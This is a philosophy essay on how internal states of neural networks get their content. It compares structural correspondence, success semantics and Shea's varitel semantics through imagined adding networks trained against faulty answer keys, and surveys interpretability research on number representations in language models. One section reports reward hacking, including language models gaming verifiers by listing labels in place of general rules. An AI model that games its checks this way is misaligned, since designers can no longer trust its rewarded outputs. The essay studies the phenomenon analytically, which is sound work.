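# When a Network's Number Structure and Its Rewards Point to Different Contents: Hybrid Theories of Representation

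## How could structure or success give an internal state its content?

A theory of content explains what makes an internal state, in a brain or a machine, stand for one thing rather than another. Some philosophers appeal to structure and hold that a state stands for something because it belongs to a set of states whose arrangement matches an arrangement in the world. Others appeal to success and hold that a state stands for whatever must be the case for the behaviour it guides to succeed. In hybrid theories, structure and success determine content together. This works well when both support the same content, but in an artificial neural network they may not, because the programs that reward a network during training sometimes reward wrong answers.

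An imaginary network learns to add two whole numbers between 0 and 9. It has a separate pattern of activation for each total from 0 to 18, and these patterns, v0 to v18, lie in a row in that order. For 2 + 3 the network goes into v5 and prints 5, and for 4 + 8 it goes into v12 and prints 12. During training, a program compares each printed answer with a key and issues a reward when the two match. The key's only error is that it lists 14 wherever the true total is 13. After enough training, the network goes into v13 for 6 + 7 and prints 14.

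The position of v13 in the row suggests that it represents 13. On that reading, the network contains the right total and a later step turns it into a wrong answer. But the network was rewarded for printing 14 because the key listed 14, so v13 may instead represent 14, or the answer that the key will accept.

### Vehicles, contents and errors

Philosophers call a physical state that represents something a vehicle. A vehicle can be a pattern of activation in the network, an ink mark on paper, or a set of cogs in Charles Babbage's difference engine, a nineteenth-century mechanical calculator. Content is what the vehicle represents, and so sets the conditions under which it is correct or incorrect. The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2018) uses "content" in *Representation in Cognitive Science* for the objects, properties and conditions that a representation is about.

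Ink marks get their content from people, who already have thoughts about numbers and take the mark "13" to stand for 13. The cogs get theirs from an engineer, who decided which position would mean which digit. Shea points out that explaining the content of thoughts in the same way leads to a regress, so at least some representations must have content that does not come from an interpreter. The patterns in the network raise the same difficulty. Training produced v13 without anyone deciding what it would mean, and a researcher who labels it afterwards may get the label wrong.

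A vehicle misrepresents when its content does not match the facts. People talk about content largely because correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. In one of Shea's examples, a man reaches the platform nearly fifteen minutes after his train has left because he is wrong about the time by fifteen minutes. The vehicle inside him has the same effects on his legs whether it is correct or not, and what makes it incorrect lies outside him. A theory of content has to explain how this is possible, and a theory on which no state could ever be wrong fails.

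Where the error is depends on what v13 represents. If v13 represents that the total is 13, it is correct, and the error occurs between v13 and the printed answer. If it represents that the total is 14, v13 misrepresents the total. If it represents that the key lists 14, it is correct, but about the key rather than the sum.

An obvious first proposal is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, meaning whatever it varies with statistically. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation", treat this as the loosest of three conceptions and describe two gaps in it. The first is that it doesn't account for error. A person who puts on prismatic glasses that flip the image will at first reach left for an object on the right, and the natural explanation is that their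 visual states misrepresent where the object is. But those states carry exactly as much information about where things are as anyone else's, so information gives no reason to call them wrong. The second gap is that one state varies with many things at once. A neuron in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch next to a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of surface texture. The adding network has the same problem, because pattern v13 occurs exactly when the total is 13, which is also exactly when the key lists a wrong answer.

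### Structural correspondence

A better proposal is based on maps. If one point on a map is closer to a second point than to a third, the cities they stand for are arranged the same way. The map and the country share a structure, and this seems to be why the map can represent the country.

Shea gives the idea an exact form. Take a set of vehicles with a relation V among them, and a set of things in the world with a relation H among them. There is a structural correspondence between V and H if and only if some function f maps the vehicles onto the things in such a way that, for every pair of vehicles vᵢ and vⱼ,

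V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

In words, two vehicles stand in the relation V exactly when the things f maps them to stand in the relation H. In the adding network, V is "comes immediately after in the row", H is "is one greater than", and f takes v0 to 0, v1 to 1 and so on. For example, pattern v13 comes immediately after v12 but not immediately after v5, and 13 is one greater than 12 but not one greater than 5. The same check works for every other pair. The definition also allows two vehicles to stand for the same thing.

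The trouble is that a structural correspondence can be found between almost anything and almost anything else, because in mathematics any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation, however arbitrary. For example, we can map a pebble to 2, a button to 3 and a coin to 1. Among these numbers, "is one greater than" holds between 2 and 1 and between 3 and 2. If we define V as the relation that holds only between the pebble and the coin and between the button and the pebble, the mapping meets the condition in the definition. The only fact about the objects we used is that there are three of them. Any of the other five ways of matching three objects with three numbers would also work, each with its own relation V. For nineteen patterns and nineteen totals, there are 19! possible matchings, or about 120 quadrillion.

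Shea uses the pebbles scattered on Horse Guards Parade, a parade ground in London, to illustrate why structural correspondence is not enough for content. Under some mapping, the pebbles already corresponded structurally to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India before the Survey of India had mapped anything. If that were enough for content, they would represent India and every other collection of the right size. The surveyors' map differs because the relation between its vehicles, distance on paper, is easy for readers to see and matches a relation the colonial regime cared about, distance on the ground.

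Admitting only natural relations, such as distance or order, on both sides might rule out the pebbles, but Shea finds this too demanding and adds that anyone who excludes some relations owes a principled reason for it. The restriction would also leave some unwanted cases. His example is the vervet monkey, which has different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so some relation among the three calls matches "higher than". But a monkey that hears the eagle call responds to that call alone. It does not compare the calls, and the match plays no part in anything it does. The sounds "one", "two" and "three", by contrast, start with no special relation to each other, but once a child has learned the sequence by heart, each word brings the next to mind, and the child can use this relation to count.

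Even a tidy, natural structure can fit more than one mapping from patterns to numbers. Suppose that f takes v0 to 1, v1 to 2 and so on, one number higher than before. This function preserves "is one greater than" just as well, and it takes v13 to 14. Requiring the mapping to preserve addition too rules f out. If the network combines its patterns for 6 and 7 into v13, f takes the three patterns to 7, 8 and 14, but 7 + 8 is 15. A mapping that doubles every number does preserve addition, because 12 + 14 is 26. Structure alone therefore doesn't determine whether a row of patterns represents the whole numbers or the even numbers.

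### Success semantics

The proposal that content comes from success has a separate origin, in F. P. Ramsey's half of a symposium, *Facts and Propositions* by Ramsey and Moore (1927). Ramsey's example is a chicken and some caterpillars. What makes the chicken's state a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous is that the actions it leads to are useful if, and only if, the caterpillars really are poisonous. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, quotes the passage along with a more general version that J. T. Whyte published in 1990, which covers all beliefs. As a formula, Whyte's version comes to this:

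A belief B has the truth condition p if and only if, for every desire d, if p holds, the action that B and d would together cause fulfils d.

If a host believes that thirteen guests are coming and wants exactly one chair for each, she sets out thirteen chairs. If she wants two glasses for each, she sets out twenty-six. Both actions are guaranteed to succeed if thirteen guests come, so this is the content of her belief. If she only wants nobody to have to stand, thirteen chairs are enough for any number of guests up to thirteen, so that desire does less to determine the number. The phrase "for every desire" is therefore important. Dokic and Engel (2004) stress it in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, arguing that results change with the desire, while the truth condition is what has to hold whichever goal the agent pursues. "Thirteen guests are coming and it is raining" also guarantees success,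 so p has to be the weakest condition that does so, which Ramsey's "only if" ensures.

This theory, which philosophers call success semantics, has an answer to the problem of error. If twelve guests come, the host's belief is false, and its falsity explains the spare chair. But the theory has two weaknesses that matter for the network.

The first problem is that several contents can explain the same success. The host's many desires help to tell one condition from another, but the network has only one outcome to go by, the reward. For 2 + 3, printing 5 earns the reward when the total is 5, when the key lists 5, and when the checking program finds a match. Where the key is sound, these conditions hold together, so the record of success gives no reason to prefer one of them. Where the key is faulty, printing 14 earns the reward whether the total is 13 or 14, so the weakest condition that guarantees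 success is the same for v13 as for v14. Two patterns at different places in the row would then have the same content.

A related objection, which Nanay takes from Simon Blackburn, is that no single belief produces success. An agent may be right about one fact and still act badly because of other things she believes. The standard reply treats beliefs as unknowns in simultaneous equations. The belief that the cookies are in the cupboard contributes to many actions, alongside different beliefs each time, and its content is whatever it contributes to all of them. This is a good reply for a person, whose beliefs enter into many actions, but it does little for v13, which so far has only one use.

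Philosophers have also long disputed whether true beliefs guarantee success. Someone may be right that the cookies are in the cupboard and right about where the cupboard is, yet fail to get them because the door is locked and she never considered a lock. Whyte answered that agents also believe that nothing stands in their way. Nanay objects that this belief is either one that agents need in order to act or whichever belief would complete the guarantee. If it is the first, its truth does not guarantee success, since people often try things that they expect may fail. If it is the second, the theory is true by definition. He keeps success semantics only for the simple states that directly guide action. Dokic and Engel defend a broader version, on which most beliefs about possible obstacles are implicit and the experience of acting would justify them if the agent formed them. According to *Still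 Unsuccessful* (2018), neither revision can handle the open-ended range of obstacles that nobody foresaw. This is perhaps the least pressing objection for the network, since little can go wrong between a printed digit and a key, but it is still a reason to ask for the condition that explains success rather than one that guarantees it.

The second weakness is that success semantics doesn't explain how a system succeeds. Its formula covers the belief, the desire, the action and the condition, but not what happens in between. A table that stores an answer for each of the hundred possible problems succeeds, entry by entry, under the same conditions as the adding network, so success semantics assigns both the same contents. But the two work differently, and if 8 + 3 is left out of training, a network that combines quantities can still get it right, while a table with no entry for it cannot.

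Peter Godfrey-Smith raised a more general form of this complaint. He argued that if a theory defines content in terms of success, the two are too closely tied for content to explain success. Saying that an action succeeded because the belief behind it was true would come close to saying that it succeeded because the condition for its success held. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* replies with an account of how ascribing contents can still yield good explanations of successful behaviour. Whether or not this reply works for beliefs and desires, the complaint is easier to meet if the theory also includes something inside the system that explains the success.

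The structure of the row of patterns helps explain how the network gets the right totals for new problems, because the later layers can treat v11 the same way whichever pair of numbers led to it. Success separates the few correspondences that matter from the quadrillions that do not. A correspondence between the row and the totals helps explain why the network earns its rewards, while one between the row and nineteen rivers in India explains nothing that the network does. Shea's theory, varitel semantics, makes content depend on a correspondence that a system uses and that explains its success. Ruth Millikan and Robert Cummins relate structure and use in other ways.

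### Verifiers, reward hacking and misgeneralization

How success and structure could come to point to different contents depends on how a network learns. Millière and Buckner (2026) outline the process in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each input by the connection's weight, adds the results, applies a further function to the sum and passes the output on. Training changes the weights little by little so that the network does better on some measure. A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of a text, and further training then adapts it to other purposes.

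Reinforcement learning with a verifier is one such further round. The verifier is a program or a model that checks an answer and issues the reward. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a response earns a reward when a verifier program accepts it. Say that the problem is 2 + 3 and that the network, still uncertain, answers 5, 6, 5 and 4 in four attempts. The verifier compares each answer with its key and returns 1, 0, 1 and 0. The training procedure then shifts the weights so that rewarded answers become more probable and the others less so. After many rounds over many problems, the network prints 5 nearly every time. The procedure receives only the verifier's marks, not the true total, and the designers rely on the marks to agree with the truth.

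Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that does not accomplish the task the designers intended. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) similarly defines it as optimizing a proxy for the designers' objective while behaving in ways that depart from the objective itself. The faulty key is a simple case. Six of the hundred problems have a total of 13 (4 + 9, 5 + 8, 6 + 7 and the same pairs in reverse). A network that adds perfectly earns 94 rewards out of 100 on this key. Occasionally during training, it prints 14 for one of the six, collects a reward, and becomes a little more likely to print 14 the next time. In the end it earns 100 out of 100, while the number of correct sums has dropped from 100 to 94. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) treats a rise in average reward alongside a decline in performance on the intended task as the signature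 of reward hacking. Reward hacking does not require a plan, and the adding network needs no information about the fault in the key beyond the rewards that the fault produces.

Verifiers for larger models have subtler gaps. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and asked them to find the rule. A good answer might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. But a verifier that checks only whether the given trains get the right labels will also accept a list of each train and its direction. Models trained with verifiers did produce such lists. Researchers disagree about how much of this the training causes. *Wrong the Same Way* describes two accounts, one in which networks inherit their hacks from the model that training started with, and another in which training amplifies them.

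Misgeneralization, in which behaviour that earned reward in training follows an unintended rule in new cases, can happen even with a verifier that never makes a mistake. Suppose the key is sound, but the training problems include only the 55 with a total below 10. A network could solve them all by adding the two numbers, or by adding them and keeping only the last digit, since a total below 10 has no other digit. Both rules give correct answers in training, so every reward is correct whichever rule the network uses. On the other 45 problems, the second rule always gives a wrong answer, such as 3 for 6 + 7. Millière and Buckner discuss the general pattern, in which a model is right for the wrong reasons and fails on cases unlike those in its training.

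The two kinds of failure differ in which answers were rewarded. In the hacking case, some wrong answers were rewarded, so the record of success itself favours 14 for 6 + 7. In the misgeneralizing network, no wrong answer was ever rewarded. Its patterns might lie in a ring of ten, with the pattern for 0 following the one for 9, and this structure would fit the last digit of a total better than the total. The rewards fit both contents equally well, since the total and its last digit were the same in all 55 training problems.

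## Does a network trained on verified maths answers meet the theory's conditions?

Under Shea's varitel semantics, v13's position in its row helps determine its content only if the adding network meets two conditions. The network must have a task function, which is an outcome that it produces robustly and that past consequences or deliberate design have made its task. It must also achieve that outcome by using the correspondence between its patterns and the numbers. Both conditions are easy to stipulate for an imaginary network but harder to establish for a real language model, because the model takes in and produces only text, numbers are abstract, and the number structure that researchers find inside the model may have no effect on its answers.

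### A task beyond text

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued against text-only models with a thought experiment. Two English speakers on separate islands communicate by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and answers one speaker in the other's place. Its answers may seem sensible, but it has no way to connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts. Similarly, a model might learn that "5" usually follows "2 + 3 =" without any of its states standing for the number five.

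Structure seems to help here, because a network's states can correspond to things it has had no contact with. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns against concluding this too quickly. Abdou and colleagues, for example, found that language models' patterns of activation for colour words resemble each other somewhat as the colours do. But the way people use "turquoise" and "navy" partly reflects how the colours look, so the models' states could match the colours only because they match the statistics of the words. In that case, the match with the words would explain the models' success. Similarly, the pattern for 12 might lie near the pattern for 13 because the two numerals occur in similar sentences.

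Williams therefore divides the question of use into two. Causal sensitivity is whether processing inside the model responds to the relations among its states. Success relevance is whether the model's success depends on how well those relations match the relations among the particular things in question. Distances among the states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy, and processing in the brain might even respond to the distances among its states, but the match with the asteroids would not explain how the frog catches flies.

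Success relevance depends on what counts as success, which is hard to decide for a language model. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and few people hear about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" now fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. The two tasks can also require different answers in arithmetic, even though sums never change. If most pages in a model's training text gave 14 as the sum of 6 and 7, a model whose task was to predict text would succeed by printing 14.

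Williams determines a model's task from its training, as Shea does with learning in animals. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), reinforces a tendency to produce probable text, whether or not it is true. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its scores serve as the reward. If people prefer an answer because it is true, its truth is part of why the model now tends to give it. On this view, a model with only pre-training has the task of producing probable text, while one with the further training can have the task of getting facts right.

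In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) reach a similar conclusion. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from the ultimate functions it fulfils by doing so. In their example, judges rank pairs of answers only for truthfulness, and training makes the preferred answers more probable. Training reinforces the internal states that help make answers true, so those states acquire the function of carrying information about the relevant facts. A model with such states can still make mistakes, since the function only has to set a standard that an answer can meet or miss.

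They reply to the octopus by comparing the model to a person who learns from other people. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it, because what they have heard goes back to people who have dealt with it. Text connects a model to the world in the same indirect way. But they don't think this kind of content is enough for understanding or for a mind. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more permissive and argue that language models satisfy key conditions of informational, causal and structural theories, and of theories that base content on function.

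Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that the further training is relatively marginal. Pre-training gives models most of their abilities, so it would be odd if their states came to be about something only through the later stage. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and content are separate matters, since simple organisms can have contentful states and an impressive system can lack them. This seems right, but it leaves open whether a task the model acquired later can give content to a number structure that formed during pre-training. Shea's theory allows this, because a correspondence that already existed can become content-giving when a system first uses it for a task.

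A less comfortable consequence is that content depends on history. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that, by coincidence, finishes pre-training with exactly the weights that another model has after both stages. The two would give the same answers to every question, but any states that get their content from the second stage in one would lack that content in the other. If the same reasoning applies to the adding network, no one could work out what v13 represents from the weights without knowing which answers earned rewards.

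These arguments concern human judges, while a verifier compares the network's answer with a key. Nobody judges whether 5 is the sum of 2 and 3 when the network is rewarded. But the key lists 5 because whoever compiled it added 2 and 3, so the answer's correctness still indirectly helps explain the reward. Writers also put true sums in pre-training texts, but pre-training rewards matching whatever comes next, including mistakes and jokes, whereas someone compiled the key to have correct answers. Correctness is therefore a large part of why training reinforced the answer for 94 of the adding network's hundred problems, but not for the six with a total of 13.

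The network's task therefore differs from producing likely text. If the answer key lists 14 for 6 + 7, the network earns a reward for printing 14 even if every page on the web has 13. The task could still be either giving the right total or giving the answer in the key. Only the first clearly involves something other than text, since the key is itself a list of numerals.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also defend a more controversial claim, that pre-training alone can sometimes give a model states about the world. Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a model trained only to predict the next move in transcripts of Othello games. It developed internal states that match the positions of the pieces. When researchers altered these states to match a board where one piece belonged to the other player, the model's predictions changed to fit that board. Coelho Mollo and Millière's explanation is that the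 same situation can give rise to many texts, so tracking the situation takes fewer weights than memorizing the texts. They expect this to happen only in limited domains. Games are favourable ones because they have fixed rules, as arithmetic does.

Williams accepts that a model with only pre-training could work this way, but wants evidence in each case. For example, a model imitating someone with poor geography might start from the true capital and then move away from it, because a false answer is more likely from that person. This closely resembles the reading of the adding network on which v13 represents 13 and a later step produces 14. Or the model might never represent the true capital and rely only on which words tend to occur together.

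Williams proposes deciding between these possibilities by altering a model's internal geometry to fit the facts more closely, separately altering it to fit the word statistics more closely, and comparing the effects on success. The test requires cases where the facts and the word statistics differ, as they probably do for Australia, which people mention more often with Sydney than with Canberra, its capital. An experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close to this test. They moved the internal states for city names away from the positions that matched the cities' real coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming the cities' countries. But they didn't alter the fit with word statistics for comparison, and they scored the answers by their truth, although the models' only task was to produce probable text.

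*Can structural correspondences ground real‐world representational content in large language models?*, the version published in *Mind & Language*, has a more favourable abstract than the preprint. The preprint's abstract ends with the obstacle that text presents, while the later one describes it as a live empirical possibility that models represent the real world, provided that researchers carefully eliminate more deflationary contents. The abstracts differ mostly in emphasis, because the preprint's introduction already describes the possibility as live.

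### Numbers as contents

Flies and capital cities have causes and effects, so they can easily help explain why a habit persisted, but the number 13 has neither. There is also a puzzle about information, because a state cannot vary with something that never varies, and 6 plus 7 is 13 whatever happens in the network.

v13 can carry information about a problem's total, even though 6 + 7 could not have had a different total, because the network could have received a different problem. "The total of this problem is 13" is true of six of the hundred problems and false of the rest, so v13 can vary with whether it is true.

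Structure does more to answer the worry about causes, because a set of physical states can correspond to a set of things that cannot act on them. Shea gives the example of a child who learns the count words by heart. The learned order of the words matches the successor relation between numbers, and Shea describes the child as having a correspondence that later processing can use. He therefore lets a relation among numbers play the role that a relation among towns plays for a map. However, he uses the example to show how a new relation among vehicles can arise, and doesn't work out what the words come to represent through it.

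He does require that the things a system's internal states correspond to be significant to the system, meaning that they matter to its task. In the cases he studies, the things that qualify are mostly natural objects, properties and kinds. Numbers can qualify when they are numbers of something. If a child counts five friends and fetches five biscuits, the child succeeds because there are five friends, and being five in number is a property of the group.

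The adding network receives only pairs of numerals, not objects to count such as friends or biscuits. The best reason to explain its success in terms of numbers is that addition connects the problems, so a network that adds can solve one it wasn't trained on. A list matching each pair to its answer would describe the same behaviour without explaining it. A sceptic can reply that the rules schools teach for adding numerals connect the problems just as well without mentioning numbers.

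Shea requires a correspondence to explain success directly, not only by way of some further correspondence. If the network's task is to give the right total, the match with numbers explains its success directly. If its task is to match the key, the match with numbers matters only because the key's numerals mostly follow the numbers, so the key's entries are better candidates for what is represented. Whether v13 can represent a number therefore depends more on what the task is than on the abstractness of numbers.

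Shea also limits his theory to subpersonal representations. He sets aside cases where content depends on a state's being conscious, on its justifying a person's beliefs, on its use in giving reasons to others, or on a structure like that of natural-language sentences. None of these seems to matter for v13, and Shea includes computers and control devices among the systems his theory is about. He also notes that a correspondence can form during the same training that makes it useful, and gives neural network models as an example. The theory applies to the pattern inside the network but not to the printed "14", which is a numeral that means fourteen because people use it that way. For the same reason, the theory would not cover the written steps of a larger model that writes out its reasoning.

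### Having a structure and using it

Like vervet monkeys' alarm calls, honeybees' dances have a structure that nothing uses. The dances show other bees where to find nectar, and they differ systematically with direction, but according to Shea a bee deciding where to fly responds to one dance and makes no use of its relations to others. Mallory's *Representation in LLMs* draws a related distinction among the representations in language models, some of which may be purely nominal, with no meaningful structure among them. Number states in a network could likewise lack a useful arrangement, or they could have one that nothing in the network uses.

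Researchers often find number structure by decoding. They train a probe, a small separate model, to predict some property from the network's activations, such as which number it is processing. An accurate probe shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the network uses it, as *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) points out. To test whether the network uses it, researchers intervene by changing the activations while the network is running and observing what happens to its output.

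Decoding and intervention can give different results. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) examines the boundaries where numbers gain a digit, such as between 9 and 10. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a probe identified the number categories perfectly at all the main layers. When the researchers shifted the activations at layer 5 along the direction that separates the categories, the model's confidence in telling numbers apart changed by 0.621, against 0.009 for random directions. At layer 23, near the point where the categories were most distinct, the change was only 0.058. The experiment involved one model and one direction, and the later layers may use the information in some other way. Still, the probe alone would have been a poor guide to where the intervention had the most effect.

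For addition, the evidence of use is much better. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models solved 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them. In GPT-J, the internal states for the numbers turned out to have a part that grows steadily with the number and parts that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a cycle of 100 and described the state for a number a as

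helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)],

where C is a matrix that converts these nine values into a pattern of activation. Each pair of cosine and sine gives the position of a hand on a dial. On the dial for 10, the hand goes round once every ten numbers, so 3 and 13 share a position. Together with the steady part, the dials form a generalized helix, a shape like a coiled spring.

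A good fit shows only that the helix can be decoded from the model's state, so the researchers used activation patching to test whether the model uses it. In a simplified version of their procedure, they run the model on 6 + 7 and store its state for 6. They then run it on 2 + 7, replace its state for 2 with the stored one, and measure how far the model's score for the answer 13 rises. Following earlier work by Engels and colleagues, they then repeated the test with the helix's approximation of the stored state. If the model uses some feature that the helix leaves out, the score should rise much less than it does with the full state.

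At the most effective layer, the full state raised the score for the right answer by an average of 8.34 across 100 pairs of problems. The helix raised it by 7.21, 86% as much. Nine components chosen to capture as much of the variation in the states as possible raised it by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no relevant effect, so the formula's flexibility doesn't explain the result. Removing the helix from the states damaged the model's performance about as much as removing the states entirely.

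Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by turning the dials, a method known as the Clock algorithm. For 6 + 7, the dial for 10 starts six tenths of the way round and turns by another seven tenths. That makes 1.3 turns, which leaves the hand at 3. The dial for 100 goes from 0.06 to 0.13 of a turn, which is the position for 13. A network can compute such turns from the cosines and sines, because

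cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y.

In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices for the two numbers to the position where the answer will appear. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the total, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into the printed answer. The helix for the total, which has nine parameters, fitted the states at some of these layers better than 27 general-purpose components did.

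The details matter because varitel semantics requires processing to be sensitive to relations among the states, not just to each state separately. Suppose the last layers of the adding network work like a table, with a separate response for each pattern. Replacing v5 with v12 would make the network print 12, but the order of the row would play no part. Shea rules out structure of this kind, where the only relevant relations among states come from how later processing reacts to each one. In the Clock algorithm, relations do help form the total, because a turn of seven tenths has the same effect from any starting point. But Nikankin and colleagues concluded in 2024 that models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics in particular neurons, rather than with a general method like this. If they are right, the overall arrangement of the number states may matter less than the helix suggests.

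Williams discusses an experiment that tests more directly for sensitivity to relations. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that when a model names the capital of Poland, certain layers add a particular vector to its internal state. When they added this vector while the model was processing other countries, the model tended to produce the right capital, such as Beijing for China or Mogadishu for Somalia, though in 37% of cases the vector had no effect. The equivalent test on the adding network would be to add the difference between v5 and v6 to v12 and see whether the network treats the result as v13.

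The helix may not be general. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the general-purpose components did better than the helix for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) describes experiments that replaced part of a model's internal state on one problem with the corresponding part from a problem with a different answer, then checked whether the model wrote the whole of the other answer. Replacing the part that lay in a set of 22 directions had this effect between 69.3% and 86.2% of the time. The 11 directions that best fitted repeating cycles accounted for 84% of the full effect in Llama3.1-8B, but only 23% in the newer Gemma4-12B-it. Number states therefore control the answers in both models, but they are arranged differently, and it is less clear which relations produce the answers in the newer model.

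GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B had only pre-training, so on Williams's account their task was to produce probable text. Kantamneni and Tegmark also patched only problems that the models could solve, where the right answer and the model's answer are the same. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) includes wrong answers. In 13 models, researchers identified a circuit, a set of units that carries out numerical processing. They altered the problem, restored the circuit's activity, and measured how far this brought the model back to the original answer, using randomly chosen units for comparison. The effect was strongest on problems that the models answered correctly. This ties the circuit to success, as the theory requires, and suggests that ordinary mistakes tend to occur where the circuit has less influence. A network that prints 14 because a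 verifier rewarded it might be different, since it could still add correctly before changing the answer.

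## What does varitel semantics say when number structure and reward disagree?

A network with only 49 possible problems is a good place to apply varitel semantics to disagreements between structure and reward, because a reader can check every answer. Shea does not discuss verifiers that reward wrong answers, so the verdicts on this network are derived from his conditions, and he might not accept all of them.

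Varitel semantics requires a task function and a correspondence that the network uses to fulfil that function. I assume for now that the network's task is to earn the verifier's reward. Earlier training and the designers' aim might also help determine the task, and some of the verdicts would then change.

The network has seven patterns of activation, p0 to p6, at equal distances around a circle. The pattern for a number a is at the point

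(cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7)),

so each pattern is about 51 degrees further round than the one before. The network adds as in the Clock algorithm, by starting at the point for the first number and turning by the angle of the second. For 2 + 3, it starts at 103 degrees, turns by another 154, stops at p5 and prints 5. For 5 + 4, it goes past p0 and stops at p2. Days of the week work the same way. If Sunday is day 0, then four days after Friday (day 5) comes Tuesday (day 2). "Total" here means a total on this seven-place ring, and there are 7 × 7 = 49 pairs of numbers to add.

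Small networks often learn much the same arrangement on their own. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes a circular layout as a consistent finding across studies of networks that learn this kind of addition. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that networks with several different designs approximate the same map from two angles to their sum.

### A verifier that accepts one too many

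Suppose a verifier accepts only the true total plus one, so for 1 + 2 it accepts 4. After training, the network earns all 49 rewards. Given 1 and 2, it starts at p1, turns two places and then one more, stops at p4 and prints 4. If p1 stands for 1, p2 for 2 and p4 for 4, the network seems to have got the sum wrong.

But suppose that every point stands for a number one higher than its name, so that p1 stands for 2, p2 for 3 and p4 for 5. The network has then combined 2 and 3 into 5, which is correct. The same thing happens with every pair. The rule that the verifier rewards is f(a, b) = a + b + 1, and the new labels are g(x) = x + 1, so on the ring

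g(f(a, b)) = a + b + 2 = (a + 1) + (b + 1) = g(a) + g(b).

Relabeling removes any constant error in this way. If the verifier accepts a + b + k, raising every label by k turns the rewarded rule into addition.

Requiring the mapping to preserve addition ruled out a shift by one for the adding network with its row of patterns, but here it selects the shift. Shea's procedure for states whose referents nothing else settles is to permute the referents and compare how accurately the correspondence holds each time. If the relation in the world is addition, the correspondence holds for none of the 49 problems under the ordinary labels and for all of them under the shifted labels. If the relation is "add, and then one more", it holds for all 49 under the ordinary labels. The procedure therefore leaves two complete descriptions of the network, and nothing about the circle favours either.

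Neither description includes an error. A third description, with ordinary labels and addition, does include one, but it fits none of the rewarded answers. A correspondence has to hold at least roughly on the occasions that explain a system's success, and being close doesn't help here because the verifier accepts only exact answers. So if the network uses its points only for printing, varitel semantics gives no reason to say that it adds wrongly.

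The label p1 occurs when the problem contains "1", which means one, but this correlation doesn't seem to settle the labels, because the network would earn the same rewards if the seven numerals were meaningless shapes. Shea often does rely on correlations of this kind. For example, a place cell, a neuron in a rat's hippocampus that fires at one location, represents that location partly because it fires there. In that case, though, the rat's success depends on where it really is.

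A second use of the same states can settle which labels are right. Suppose the network also learned to hand out one biscuit for each child in a picture, with a verifier that made no mistakes. If a picture of four children puts the network into p4, and p4 leads it to hand out four biscuits, then p4 stands for four. If the picture puts it into p3 instead, the shifted labels are right. Rewards in this task depend on the number of children, so renaming the states cannot change which labels explain the rewards.

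Shea reasons similarly about the brain's system for estimating quantities, which registers the approximate number of dots, tones or flashes in one common code. He considers whether the code has a different content for each kind of thing, but concludes that it represents number in general, because this better explains how people compare quantities across the senses. If the ordinary labels are right, p4 also stands for four when the network adds 1 and 2. If the biscuit routine then uses that sum, three children get four biscuits, and this failure is explained by p4 misrepresenting the number of children. The printed 4 could still correctly report the answer that the verifier accepts.

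### An answer key with five errors

Relabeling the points doesn't remove scattered errors. For example, an answer key might be right for 44 problems and wrong for five, including 3 + 3, for which it lists 2 instead of 6. The key also lists 2 for 3 + 6, which is correct. It therefore gives the same answer when two different numbers are added to 3, which can't happen in addition on a ring of seven, whatever numbers the points stand for.

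Training on this key could produce three kinds of network. A plain adder ignores the errors and earns 44 rewards. A network with an override adds on its circle but has a separate component that recognizes the five faulty problems and replaces the answer before printing. A single-route network has no such component, and for 3 + 3 it goes straight to p2 on its circle. The point where the network stops on its circle could stand for the total or for the answer in the key. This table gives the number of problems, out of 49, on which the stopping point matches each, along with the rewards the network earns.

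| Network | Agrees with the total | Agrees with the key | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adder | 49 | 44 | 44 |
| Adder with override | 49 | 44 | 49 |
| Single route | 44 | 49 | 49 |

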